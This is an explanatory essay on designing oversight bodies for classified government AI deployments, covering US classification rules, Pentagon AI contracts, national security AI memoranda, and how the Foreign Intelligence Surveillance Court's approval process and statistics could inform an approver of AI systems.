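# Designing oversight bodies for AI deployments that cannot be publicly audited

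## Why some AI deployments stay secret, and who watches them now

Governments use some artificial intelligence in secret. An intelligence agency might run a language model over intercepted messages, or an air force might use image recognition to find vehicles in drone footage, and the people who work on the system are legally forbidden to describe it. A classified AI system is an AI model, along with its data and procedures, whose use or details are secret by law for national security reasons. Reporters, outside researchers and most judges cannot inspect one. Any checking is done by overseers, which are bodies outside the chain of command running the system that may examine it and report on it or restrain it. Overseers also do most of their work in secret, so the public has to take much on trust.

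The United States has several such bodies, which Congress created to deal with wiretapping, counterterrorism, and ordinary waste and fraud years before the military began putting commercial language models on its secret networks. How well they suit AI depends first on how the secrecy works.

### How information becomes classified

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets out the rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only if the official has the authority to do so; the government owns, produces or controls the information; it falls into a listed category; and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that could reasonably follow from disclosure. The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

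The categories are broad and include weapons systems, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. A model that sorts surveillance data could fit several of them, and so could a list of its mistakes. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. This rule is especially relevant to AI because agencies want to use it, among other things, to find connections across large amounts of seemingly harmless data.

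A fresh decision to classify is called original classification. The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates may make one, as may anyone to whom they delegate the power in writing. Far more people classify derivatively. Anyone who copies or summarises a classified source, or follows an agency's classification guide, must carry the old markings forward and needs no special authority to do so. The government counted 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones in fiscal year 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original (Price, 2017, *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*). One early ruling that an AI programme is secret can therefore spread to later test results, error logs and contracts without anyone asking again whether disclosure would do harm.

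Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. They also must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, though the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court. Secrecy normally lasts ten years and can last twenty-five, and an AI model in use today will be long out of service by then. People with lawful access to a document may challenge its classification, with protection from retribution and an appeal to an interagency panel, but an outsider who has never seen the document can hardly use that route.

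Classification practice falls well short of the order. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a government notice to industry described hundreds of original classifiers using archaic software, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. The deputy defence secretary has ordered a small trial of an AI-aided replacement, which could eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling but could also produce misclassification faster.

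### What secrecy closes off

Reporters rely on human sources and documents, and secrecy rules restrict both. People with access to secrets sign nondisclosure agreements that can require them to submit their writing for review before publication. Anyone may request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the act exempts properly classified material. An agency may even classify a record after receiving a request for it, if a senior official takes part and reviews each document individually.

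A recent lawsuit shows some of what the act can still produce. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Of the contracts it obtained, only OpenAI's dealt with a deployment on a classified network, and the site was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other companies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on the same records and reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. A contract can show what the government ordered, but not how often the system errs once soldiers and analysts are using it.

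Someone who sues over the use of a system, rather than for records about it, usually has to show that the system affected them personally, but secrecy hides whether it did. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case.

Independent testing fails because outside researchers can probe only the commercial version of ChatGPT. The version on a secret network may have different settings, data and surrounding software, so their results may not hold for it. Government policy has also moved testing further from outside view. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), explain that the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, while the Trump administration has brought testing inside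 the national security agencies.

### The double black box

People with the right clearance can get past these barriers, but they then face the opacity of the AI model itself. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes this combination in the Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*. Her outer box is national security decision-making, where much is classified, courts largely defer to the executive, and Congress is short of staff and expertise. The inner box is the AI model, because its users, and generally even its programmers, cannot follow the steps that lead from an input to a recommendation. For example, an analyst whose model flags a man as a likely courier may see the score and all the data behind it and still not know why the score is high.

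Deeks wants secret government action to be lawful, effective, accountable and justified, and she argues that AI makes each of these harder to check. An overseer who asks whether an operation was legal must now also work out whether the AI tool complied with the law. To judge whether a policy was sensible, they need to know how good the model's predictions were. It is harder to assign blame when an algorithm made the error. And officials who could already avoid defending a decision because it was classified may now rely on a system nobody can explain.

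Her argument applies even when officials act in good faith. Those who work in secret have the same cognitive biases as everyone else, and secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink because fewer people with other views are involved.

The analogy between the two boxes is limited, because a clearance can in principle open the outer box completely but doesn't help with the inner one. Human judgement is also opaque, but a model is easier to test because a tester can give it a thousand slightly different cases and count the errors. This can show that a system misidentifies ambulances without anyone understanding every internal step. But such testing requires technical skill and access to the system as the agency runs it, which a cleared lawyer reviewing documents lacks.

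### What is publicly known about AI on classified networks

Most public knowledge is about the Pentagon, which grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 is for classified data, and Level 7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive work.

In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Biddle, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence, and these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. For a time Anthropic was the only one of the four with models in classified work, through the software company Palantir. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of suppliers for Levels 6 and 7. DefenseScoop's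 *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The German broadcaster DW counted seven, without Oracle. It was unclear whether all of them were already authorised to operate on the secret networks, and Pentagon spokespersons did not respond to DefenseScoop's request for more information.

By September the suppliers had changed again. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models after a dispute over contractual limits on their use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted Michael as saying that personnel using Maven, Palantir's military data platform, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than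 Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. An overseer that had spent the spring learning how one model behaved would have had to start again with its replacements.

The scale of classified use is harder to establish. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general AI portal, is a Level 5 platform, for unclassified work. In its first five months, more than 1.3 million department personnel used it and set up hundreds of thousands of agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported its expansion that August. For classified work, the May press release, as DefenseScoop quoted it, used phrases such as "augment warfighter decision-making".

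The most concrete classified use described in Deeks's Just Security essay is computer vision that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity, and ultimately for potential targets. She also writes that AI increasingly drives cyber operations, and that the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) are among the agencies that have begun to use AI in decisions and operations, but she does not say what either agency does with it. Outsiders can therefore name the suppliers and guess at the purposes, but they have no way to learn which decisions the models influence or how often the models are wrong.

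### The rules in late 2026

Civilian agencies work under published AI rules, set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought issued them as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. Agencies must follow minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, stop using it if they cannot properly reduce its risks, and keep an annual inventory of their AI uses. These rules do not apply to AI in national security systems, which are broadly government computer systems that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or that handle classified information. For those, Vought refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI and its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence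 Reporting* (2026) also excludes national security systems from the inventories, along with all AI used within the intelligence community, so for these uses the inventories do not give outsiders the simplest aid to scrutiny, a list of what exists.

National security systems had their own detailed rulebook from October 2024 until June 2026. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which barred agencies from using AI for nine listed purposes. For example, they could not use it to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision.

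A second list covered high-impact uses, which were allowed with safeguards. It included real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty. Before such a use, an agency had to write a risk assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have a reviewer not directly involved in building the system evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

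Under the framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a renewable period of up to a year after finding that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer then had three days to tell the department head and the president's national security adviser, who also received each agency's yearly inventory of high-impact uses. The public was to get a count of waivers and as much other information as secrecy allowed. The system was fairly demanding, but it relied on self-policing. The "independent" reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer, and the most informative reports stayed within the executive branch, where no outside body could act on them.

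On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework. The administration's fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The new memorandum replaces the nine prohibited purposes with three broad ones. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Systems must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for meeting these requirements, and the memorandum names no overseer outside their chain of command.

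Much of the detail was left to three other documents, due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon was to update Directive 3000.09. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, were to write a policy for governing AI in these systems. It was to include reporting requirements and be as consistent with the civilian rules as they thought appropriate. Trump had re-established that committee the same month, and Edwards (2026) noted in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that the NSA's director became national manager for the systems concerned. The NSA therefore both uses AI and has authority over the systems that AI runs on. The third document was a classified annex. The White House memorandum of 2024 also had one, so under both presidents some of the rules have been secret, and an overseer without clearance could not check a system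 against them.

Opinions differ on how much the new memorandum changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) accused it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In the essay with Nguyen, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, saw more continuity than change because both presidents put responsibility on human commanders. He worried about whether this White House would respect the checks that make such responsibility meaningful. Nguyen pointed out that, even with both memorandums, nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use.

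Horowitz is right about the principle, but the rule that set the procedures is gone, unless the new governance policy restores it. That rule required agencies to produce inventories, waiver records and written risk assessments for national security AI, the documents an investigator asks for first.

### The existing overseers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules in secret on government applications under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the US law on surveillance for foreign intelligence. Under Section 702 of the act, it approves a whole programme of surveillance of foreigners abroad without ruling on individual targets. AI comes before the court only when it is involved in surveillance under the act, so the court would never review a model that searches drone footage for targets.

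An inspector general (IG) is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it, reporting to both the agency's head and Congress. The Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA each have one. Their remit covers their agency's programmes generally, so they can examine an AI system without a new law.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats and needs a quorum of three members to act. It reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises on them, but it cannot give agencies orders.

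Congress oversees the intelligence agencies through one committee in each chamber, and the military mainly through the two armed services committees. Members have the most formal power of any overseer because they can summon officials, change the law and withhold money, but they may not know what to ask about. In February 2026, Common Cause and two other advocacy groups asked these committees to require recurring reports on the AI capabilities in classified systems, the policies that govern their use and how those policies are enforced (Common Cause, 2026). The request suggests that such reports were not already routine.

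### What counts as real authority

Legal titles are a poor guide to what these bodies can do when an agency does not want oversight. An overseer that meets five conditions has real authority over a classified AI system.

1. It learns of the system. Someone must have a duty to tell the overseer that the system exists, at the latest soon after first use, and to tell it again when the agency swaps the model or finds a new purpose for it.
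2. It can examine the system. Documents and interviews will do for the outer of Deeks's two boxes. The inner one calls for the model itself, the records of its use, and staff who know how to test it.
3. It can change what happens. The plainest form is a power to refuse or suspend a use. A weaker form obliges a named official to answer a finding by a fixed date. Advice alone counts to the extent that agencies take it.
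4. It survives conflict with those it oversees. After a report that angers an agency head or a president, the overseer still has its members, its budget and its access.
5. It can tell outsiders whether the oversight is working. This does not require publishing target lists or a model's weak points. Outsiders need to know roughly how many systems the overseer examined, how often it objected and what the agency did next, and they need some reason to believe the answers.

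## Approval in advance by a secret court

Of the existing overseers, only the FISC routinely has the power to stop an operation before it starts. Outside emergencies, an agency that wants to wiretap a suspected spy in the United States must first get approval from one of the court's judges. Anyone designing a body to license classified AI systems would probably start from this model, which has more than forty years of statistics. Those statistics are easy to misread because the court does much of its work before the government formally files anything.

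### From draft to order

The FISC has eleven judges from the regular federal courts, and one of them is on duty in Washington each week. Reggie Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, explained the procedure in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. To get a surveillance order, the government must show probable cause that its target is either a foreign power or someone acting as its agent. It must also show probable cause that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" the government wants to monitor, such as a phone number or an email account. An ordinary application goes through six steps.

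1. At least seven days before it wants a ruling, the Justice Department sends the court a proposed application. This is nearly complete but lacks the required signatures, and it includes the order that the department would like the judge to sign.
2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often telephones the department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses.
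3. The judge reads the draft and the analysis and forms a preliminary view. The judge may be ready to approve, or may want conditions, more facts or a hearing.
4. The staff lawyer passes this view to the department, which can add information, amend the application, ask for a hearing, go ahead unchanged or give up.
5. If it goes ahead, the department files a signed final application.
6. The judge rules. The judge can sign the proposed order, shorten it, redraft it completely or add a supplemental order, which often requires the government to report back. A judge who refuses must give written reasons.

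The Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application attends the hearing, along with an agency witness who knows the facts. Nobody appears for the target, although since 2015 the court has been able to call on an outside lawyer in some cases. The court's staff talk to government lawyers daily and tend to ask for a meeting when a draft application involves a new technology or surveillance technique. The court also keeps the staff analysis and the judge's notes, so that whoever handles a renewal can see what worried the last judge. An approver of AI systems would need to keep similar records, since agencies update their models often and the reviewers may change.

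The fourth step has the largest effect on the statistics, because once the department knows a judge intends to refuse, it has little reason to file a final application and receive an official denial.

### Two approval rates for one year

The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. Of these, 250 included requests for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250, modifying the proposed orders in eight. The department's letter also gives figures from the courts' administrative office, which starts its count with draft applications. By that count, the court granted 157 of 257 applications (61%) as requested, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

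Both counts are correct. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says in its report for 2024 that it counts every final application, plus any draft the government dropped after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. It also records an order as modified if the court's review led to a substantive change between the draft and the final version. The Justice Department starts counting at the final filing. By then the government has dropped the drafts it expected the court to reject, and most of the court's changes are already in the text. The difference between 257 and 254 matches the three full denials, which suggests that the government abandoned those three as drafts.

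The courts' category of modifications includes new reporting requirements, shorter authorisations, different descriptions of the target and changes to the rules on handling Americans' information. A partial denial means the court allowed some targets, accounts or methods and refused others. The office does not count changes the government makes to the application itself, such as extra facts to support probable cause. Some of the 157 applications "granted as asked" may therefore have passed only after the court demanded better evidence.

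The table gives the courts' count for three years, covering only electronic surveillance and physical searches.

| Year | Applications | Granted as asked | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 (69%) | 353 (26%) | 47 (3%) | 24 (2%) |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 (74%) | 64 (21%) | 15 (5%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 (6%) | 3 (1%) |

One application from 2024 was still waiting for a ruling when the year ended. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, which compiles the official figures, shows that in the years between, the share granted as requested stayed between 68% and 74%. The 2025 share, 61%, is the lowest since at least 2017. The number of applications fell by more than four-fifths over the same period.

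Comparisons with earlier decades can easily go wrong. For 2017, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported 26 full denials across all types of application, including requests for business records; 24 of them concerned surveillance or searches. The Washington Times (2018) called the rejections a record and compared them with 21 in the court's previous four decades or so. Emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018) objected that the new counting standard was only two and a half years old and could not support a judgement about the court's whole history. The objection was right, because the Department of Justice (2018) counted 1,349 final applications and no denials for the same year, so by the old method 2017 would have looked like most other years.

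Under that method there had been almost no denials. EPIC's table lists none before 2003 and only a few in the decade after. Congress ordered the new count in June 2015, and the first report listed five denials in less than seven months. Walton (2013) had earlier hinted at how much the old figures left out, reporting in a follow-up letter that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September of that year had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. For all of 2013, the Justice Department counted 34 modified orders among 1,588 surveillance applications, or about 2%. Walton's figure covered more kinds of matter and more kinds of change, and he admitted that deciding whether the court had caused a substantial change could be "a judgment call". Even so, the gap is too wide for definitions of "substantial" to explain all of it.

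The timing of the changes has also shifted. In 2017 the court modified 154 final applications, compared with 353 modifications in the courts' wider count. In 2025 it modified eight final applications, compared with 82 in the wider count. The government and the court now seem to settle nearly everything before the final filing, although the two sets of figures don't match perfectly because the Justice Department's figure for 2025 leaves out applications for searches alone. Looking only at final applications would give the impression that the court had almost stopped intervening in 2025, although that year it changed an unusually large share of what it received.

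### What a high approval rate can hide

Critics have long taken the approval rate as a sign that the court is a rubber stamp. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate in 2013 that the government's "rather remarkable success rate" raised a serious question about whether the court did the job Congress had created it for. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* calls the court an anomaly among federal courts because the government is ordinarily the only party.

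Judges on the court reject the "rubber stamp" label. James Boasberg, who sat on it from 2014 to 2021 and became its presiding judge, told a privacy conference in March 2026 that the court requires changes to about 20% of applications before approving them. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reports him saying that judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use this computer, and how it knows that a contact was not innocent. Judges who ask such questions are testing the evidence, not just checking the paperwork.

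Conor Clarke argued in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) that the approval rate cannot settle the dispute. Between 1979 and 2012 the court received 33,900 requests and denied eleven. Clarke attributes this to the government choosing which requests to make. Its lawyers know what the judges want, because they have filed thousands of applications and the court tells them its preliminary view. They seldom file when they can predict a loss, because an application takes time and expert labour and they don't want to embarrass themselves before judges they will meet again.

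An example shows how far this can distort the rate. Suppose an agency wants to watch 100 people and has strong evidence on 40, fair evidence on 30 and weak evidence on 30. A lax court would approve the strong and fair cases, while a strict court would approve only the strong ones.

| | Lax court | Strict court |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate if the agency files all 100 | 70% | 40% |
| Applications if the agency files only those it expects to win | 70 | 40 |
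| Approval rate for those applications | 100% | 100% |

A strict court and a court that signed anything put in front of it would both have a perfect approval rate. The court that signed anything would receive 100 applications, and 30 more people would be under surveillance than with the strict court.

Suppose a strict judge replaces a lax one without warning. The agency files 70 applications as usual and the judge rejects 30, for an approval rate of 57%. The next year, the agency knows what the judge will accept, so it files only 40 and the judge approves them all, despite being just as strict as before. The approval rate mostly measures how well the applicant predicts the judge's decisions, so refusals appear when something surprises the applicant.

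Counting drafts helps, but it misses requests that the agency never drafted. If the agency submits drafts for ten of the fair cases, the strict court sees 50 drafts and turns down ten. The approval rate is then 80% for drafts and 100% for final applications, and neither figure includes the 50 people for whom the agency never wrote an application.

Modification rates have a similar weakness. An agency that expects the judge to cut something can ask for more than it needs. And if a court always adds the same reporting rule, the government can lower the modification rate by putting the rule in its drafts, even though the targets get the same protection as when the court adds it.

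This makes the drop in 2025 hard to interpret. The court may have become stricter, the government may have made bolder requests, or the remaining applications may have been harder cases. The long fall in the number of applications is also hard to interpret. A strict court could have deterred weak requests, or the government could have moved to other legal powers. The emptywheel post points out that the government can sometimes continue its wiretapping under other powers if the court rejects a practice.

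Ordinary criminal wiretaps are a useful baseline because judges also approve them after hearing only from the government. Clarke found that courts approved 99.93% of the 50,419 requests state and federal agencies made between 1968 and 2012, compared with 99.97% at the FISC. Approval was even more common from 2008 to 2012, when, according to Walton's first letter, judges refused only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications. emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017) put the refusal rate for 2016 at 0.06%. The comparison is fair only with the FISC's final applications, since no comparable count of drafts exists for ordinary wiretaps.

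Clarke used the same evidence to answer James Carr, a former FISC judge who had defended the court by writing that it approves so much because the legal standard is low. Clarke replied that approval should then be rarer where police have to prove more, and it isn't. Police who want to keep a search secret for a time must justify both the search and the delay, yet courts approved 760 of 763 such requests in the year to September 2008. Connecticut courts approved a smaller share, about 90%, of the requests for domestic abuse restraining orders that they decided after hearing only one side. Clarke cites this as another lopsided result. The lower rate also fits his explanation, though he doesn't say so, because people seeking restraining orders seldom have much practice at it.

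A critic can answer that this baseline makes both systems look bad, and Clarke accepts that the objection is credible. He also notes in a footnote that prosecutors usually want to use a criminal wiretap at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to throw the evidence out, while most foreign intelligence surveillance never reaches trial. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it meant to use certain FISA information. The first approval therefore matters more at the FISC than in an ordinary court, because a second judge will rarely review the case with the target's lawyer present.

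Judges change about a third of the orders put before them, which shows that they read the applications and don't simply rubber-stamp them. They may still miss bad applications, because a judge who hears only one side can test only what that side has written down. In December 2019, after investigators found errors in FBI applications that the court had approved, the court ordered the government to explain how it would ensure that applications were accurate.

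### Approving a programme

Case-by-case court approval is a poor model for overseeing AI, because a system that ranks intercepted messages may make thousands of choices an hour, and no judge could approve each one. Section 702 is a closer fit, because the court approves only the rules and agency staff then pick the targets. In 2025 the court issued three Section 702 orders, and ODNI estimated that there were 349,823 targets, a fifth more than in 2024.

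The government starts by submitting a yearly certification, in which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies will collect. The certification also includes procedures for targeting, minimisation and querying. Targeting procedures set out how analysts establish that someone is a foreigner outside the United States. Minimisation procedures limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans whose messages they collect incidentally, and querying procedures govern searches of the collected material.

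Walton described a slower version of the ordinary process, in which the government submits a draft about a month before the final filing and several staff lawyers read it. The judge checks that the certification has all its required parts and that the procedures comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and must then write an opinion. If the judge finds a defect, the court orders the government to correct it within 30 days or to stop, or not begin, the programme. This order is more useful than a flat refusal because it identifies the defect and sets a deadline, but leaves the agency to decide whether the programme is worth repairing.

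A certification for AI could work in much the same way. An agency would state the model's purpose, the data it may use, the error rates it expects, and the decisions a person must make. The approver would check these against the law, set conditions and require reports. The court has already come close to this. According to The American Prospect (2026), a March 2026 ruling reportedly requires agencies to re-engineer the tools that filter their Section 702 data. If the report is right, the judge set terms for how software must work as well as how analysts must behave.

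The approval figures for whole programmes look quite different from those for individual targets. In 2024 the court ruled on three certifications and approved all three with modifications. With so few cases, a percentage is almost meaningless, and the judge's changes are far more informative.

A judge who approves a programme reviews written rules that people may not follow, and this weakness is worse for AI. Blakeway-Phillips (2025), summarising the court's 2024 ruling for a public archive of court cases, notes that some FBI staff had repeatedly misapplied the standard for searching the data. The problem was smaller than in 2018, when the court found the FBI's practice deficient partly because of large-scale searches without suspicion. In 2024 the court approved the certification, told the FBI to keep up training and oversight, and added reporting requirements. It could respond to these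 errors because the government had reported them.

With AI, even perfect compliance with the written rules would not guarantee that a system still works as well as it did when it was approved. A rule that "analysts shall review every match" can stay the same while a new model doubles the number of false matches they have to review. AI systems can also change too quickly for yearly approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records that the government submitted its main Section 702 renewal on 17 January 2025 and that the court ruled on 18 March. Two months is reasonable for a set of legal procedures that lasts a year, but the Pentagon moved most of its classified work from one company's models to others within months. A yearly AI certification would therefore have to specify which changes to a model require a new review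 before the year ends.

### The refusals of 2025

The court refused two government requests in early 2025 and published opinions explaining why. Unlike the annual totals, these cases show what a refusal does in practice.

In January the court rejected an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique. ODNI (2025) released the opinion the following July, with the legal reasoning visible and the technique blacked out. The FBI had failed to show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each facility the technique would target. The judge had appointed an outside adviser because the case raised new or significant legal questions.

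The court refused because the FBI had not met a statutory test built around the word "facility", which is easy to apply to a telephone and much harder to apply to some newer tools. It did not need to decide whether the technique worked or was worth the intrusion. An earlier case depended on the same word, but the court approved that request. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the FBI submitted a draft application in December 2018 and a final one in 2019, and approval came in March 2020 with a new reading of "facilities". A novel request can thus take well over a year, even though routine ones move on a seven-day cycle. When a statute is written for one technology, a judge's decision about a newer one can depend on how broadly the statute's words can be read. Lawmakers who want an approver to judge AI on accuracy or on harm to bystanders will have to write those tests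 into the law.

The January refusal also shows how the statistics can omit a case. The Justice Department's 2025 figures include no refused application for electronic surveillance, possibly because the government had filed this one in 2024. One surveillance application from 2024 was still pending at the end of that year. Someone who read only the department's letter would not know that the court had turned down a whole technique.

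The other refusal concerned an entire programme. In April 2024 Congress widened FISA's definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international drug trade, including synthetic drugs and opioids, and the government asked for a new Section 702 certification on that subject. ODNI (2025) published both of the court's rulings in redacted form. In February the court found the package generally lawful but objected to the minimisation and querying procedures of the NSA and the CIA. FISA requires information about Americans to be necessary to the government's foreign intelligence purpose, not merely related to it. The agencies' procedures did not properly include this higher standard, and the court held on these "narrow grounds" that they violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

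The government rewrote the procedures and resubmitted the certification, and the court approved it on 9 April. The programme began with a tighter rule on Americans' information. Under the approved terms, the FBI may give the NSA and the CIA technical help but receives none of the collected material for its own operations or analysis.

Depending on the method, a tally might count this case as a refusal, an approval or a modification, but none of these would show that a judge found a specific legal defect and the agencies had to fix it before they could start. The judge did not object to the programme's purpose, which Congress had already chosen. An approver of AI with the same powers could, for example, insist on better safeguards for a targeting model but still have no say in whether the military should use one.

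### Better measures for an approver of AI

Agency lawyers will learn what a body that approves AI systems accepts and bring it little else, as they do with the FISC. Its approval rate will therefore drift towards 100% however careful the body is, so publishing only that rate won't show how well it reviews applications.

The approver should count and log each possible use when an agency first raises it, and record the reason if the agency later drops the idea. The courts' report for 2017 took a small step in this direction by describing three matters in which the court told the government it was considering an outside adviser, and the government then gave up its draft or changed it enough to avoid the legal question. Earlier reports had not described such cases. A log would still miss ideas that an agency abandoned without telling anyone, but it would catch more than a record of formal filings.

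Changes should be graded by their effect. The courts' office counts a shorter authorisation and a rewritten set of privacy rules in the same column. For AI, raising the threshold for flagging people may matter more than requiring ten extra reports to the approver. An approver could therefore separate changes to paperwork from changes to what the system does: the data it may search, the people it may flag, the score at which it flags them, and the actions that may follow without human review.

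The approver also needs to know which activities were never submitted to it. The FISC's figures cover only surveillance under FISA, and a refused practice can sometimes continue under another legal authority. For AI, the relevant figure is the share of systems in use that have a current approval for their present model and purpose. If an agency runs 60 systems and the approver has reviewed 20 and approved them all, its approval rate is 100% but its coverage is 33%.

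None of this measures whether the decisions were good, so each approval should include a forecast that someone can check later. If an agency predicts that its model will wrongly flag one person in 10,000, and an audit of the logs after six months finds one in 2,000, the approver can reopen the case. Over many systems, the approver can also learn which offices give honest forecasts and whether its own reviewers tend to believe optimistic ones. The FISC has no equivalent for most individual orders, because "probable cause" is not a numerical prediction. AI systems produce errors that can be counted, at least where someone can later establish the truth, so an approver of AI could measure its own judgement far better than a surveillance court can.

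The most direct way around the selection problem is to have an independent tester write some of the applications. The tester could write realistic requests with known flaws, such as test data that doesn't match the battlefield or an error rate calculated on the wrong group of people, and mix them in with the real ones. If the tester plants 20 in a year and the reviewers catch 14, the detection rate is 70%, however well the agency chooses what to file. A second team could also review a random sample of real approvals without knowing the first result. Frequent disagreement would mean that approval depends too much on who is on duty. Both methods need staff with security clearances who weren't part of the original decision, and planted requests take effort to make convincing because real ones follow months of correspondence.

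## Outside lawyers who argue against the government in closed court

In most FISC cases, nobody argues against the government's application. The judge and the court's staff can spot a poorly supported claim about who uses a phone, but they are less likely to notice a fact the agency left out or a reading of the law that nobody present had reason to propose.

When Congress debated the FISC in 1978, Senator William Hathaway suggested designating someone to protect the rights of the person about to be tapped (Patel and Koreh, 2022, *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*). Most members were content without one, because judges also issue ordinary search warrants after hearing only one side. That comparison no longer held once the court began approving whole programmes. A 2001 law let the government gather records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the court agreed that the NSA could therefore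 collect phone records in bulk, since some would reveal people linked to such an investigation. An opposing lawyer would have objected that this reading makes almost any record relevant. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York heard that objection from the American Civil Liberties Union and ruled that the law did not authorise the programme.

By then the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had exposed the programme, and the lack of a lawyer opposing the government in the FISC had become a political issue. The PCLOB recommended outside advocates for privacy rights (Laperruque 2025, *Statement for the Record*), and Congress created them in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015.

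### When the court must appoint someone

The act created a panel of amici curiae ("friends of the court") for the FISC and its appeals court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (FISCR). They are security-cleared outside lawyers and other experts who advise the judges, often by arguing against the government. Some reformers had wanted a stronger adversary, but Congress chose a narrower rule. A judge must appoint a panel member when the judge thinks an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the judge finds an appointment not appropriate. The judge may also appoint an amicus in any other case.

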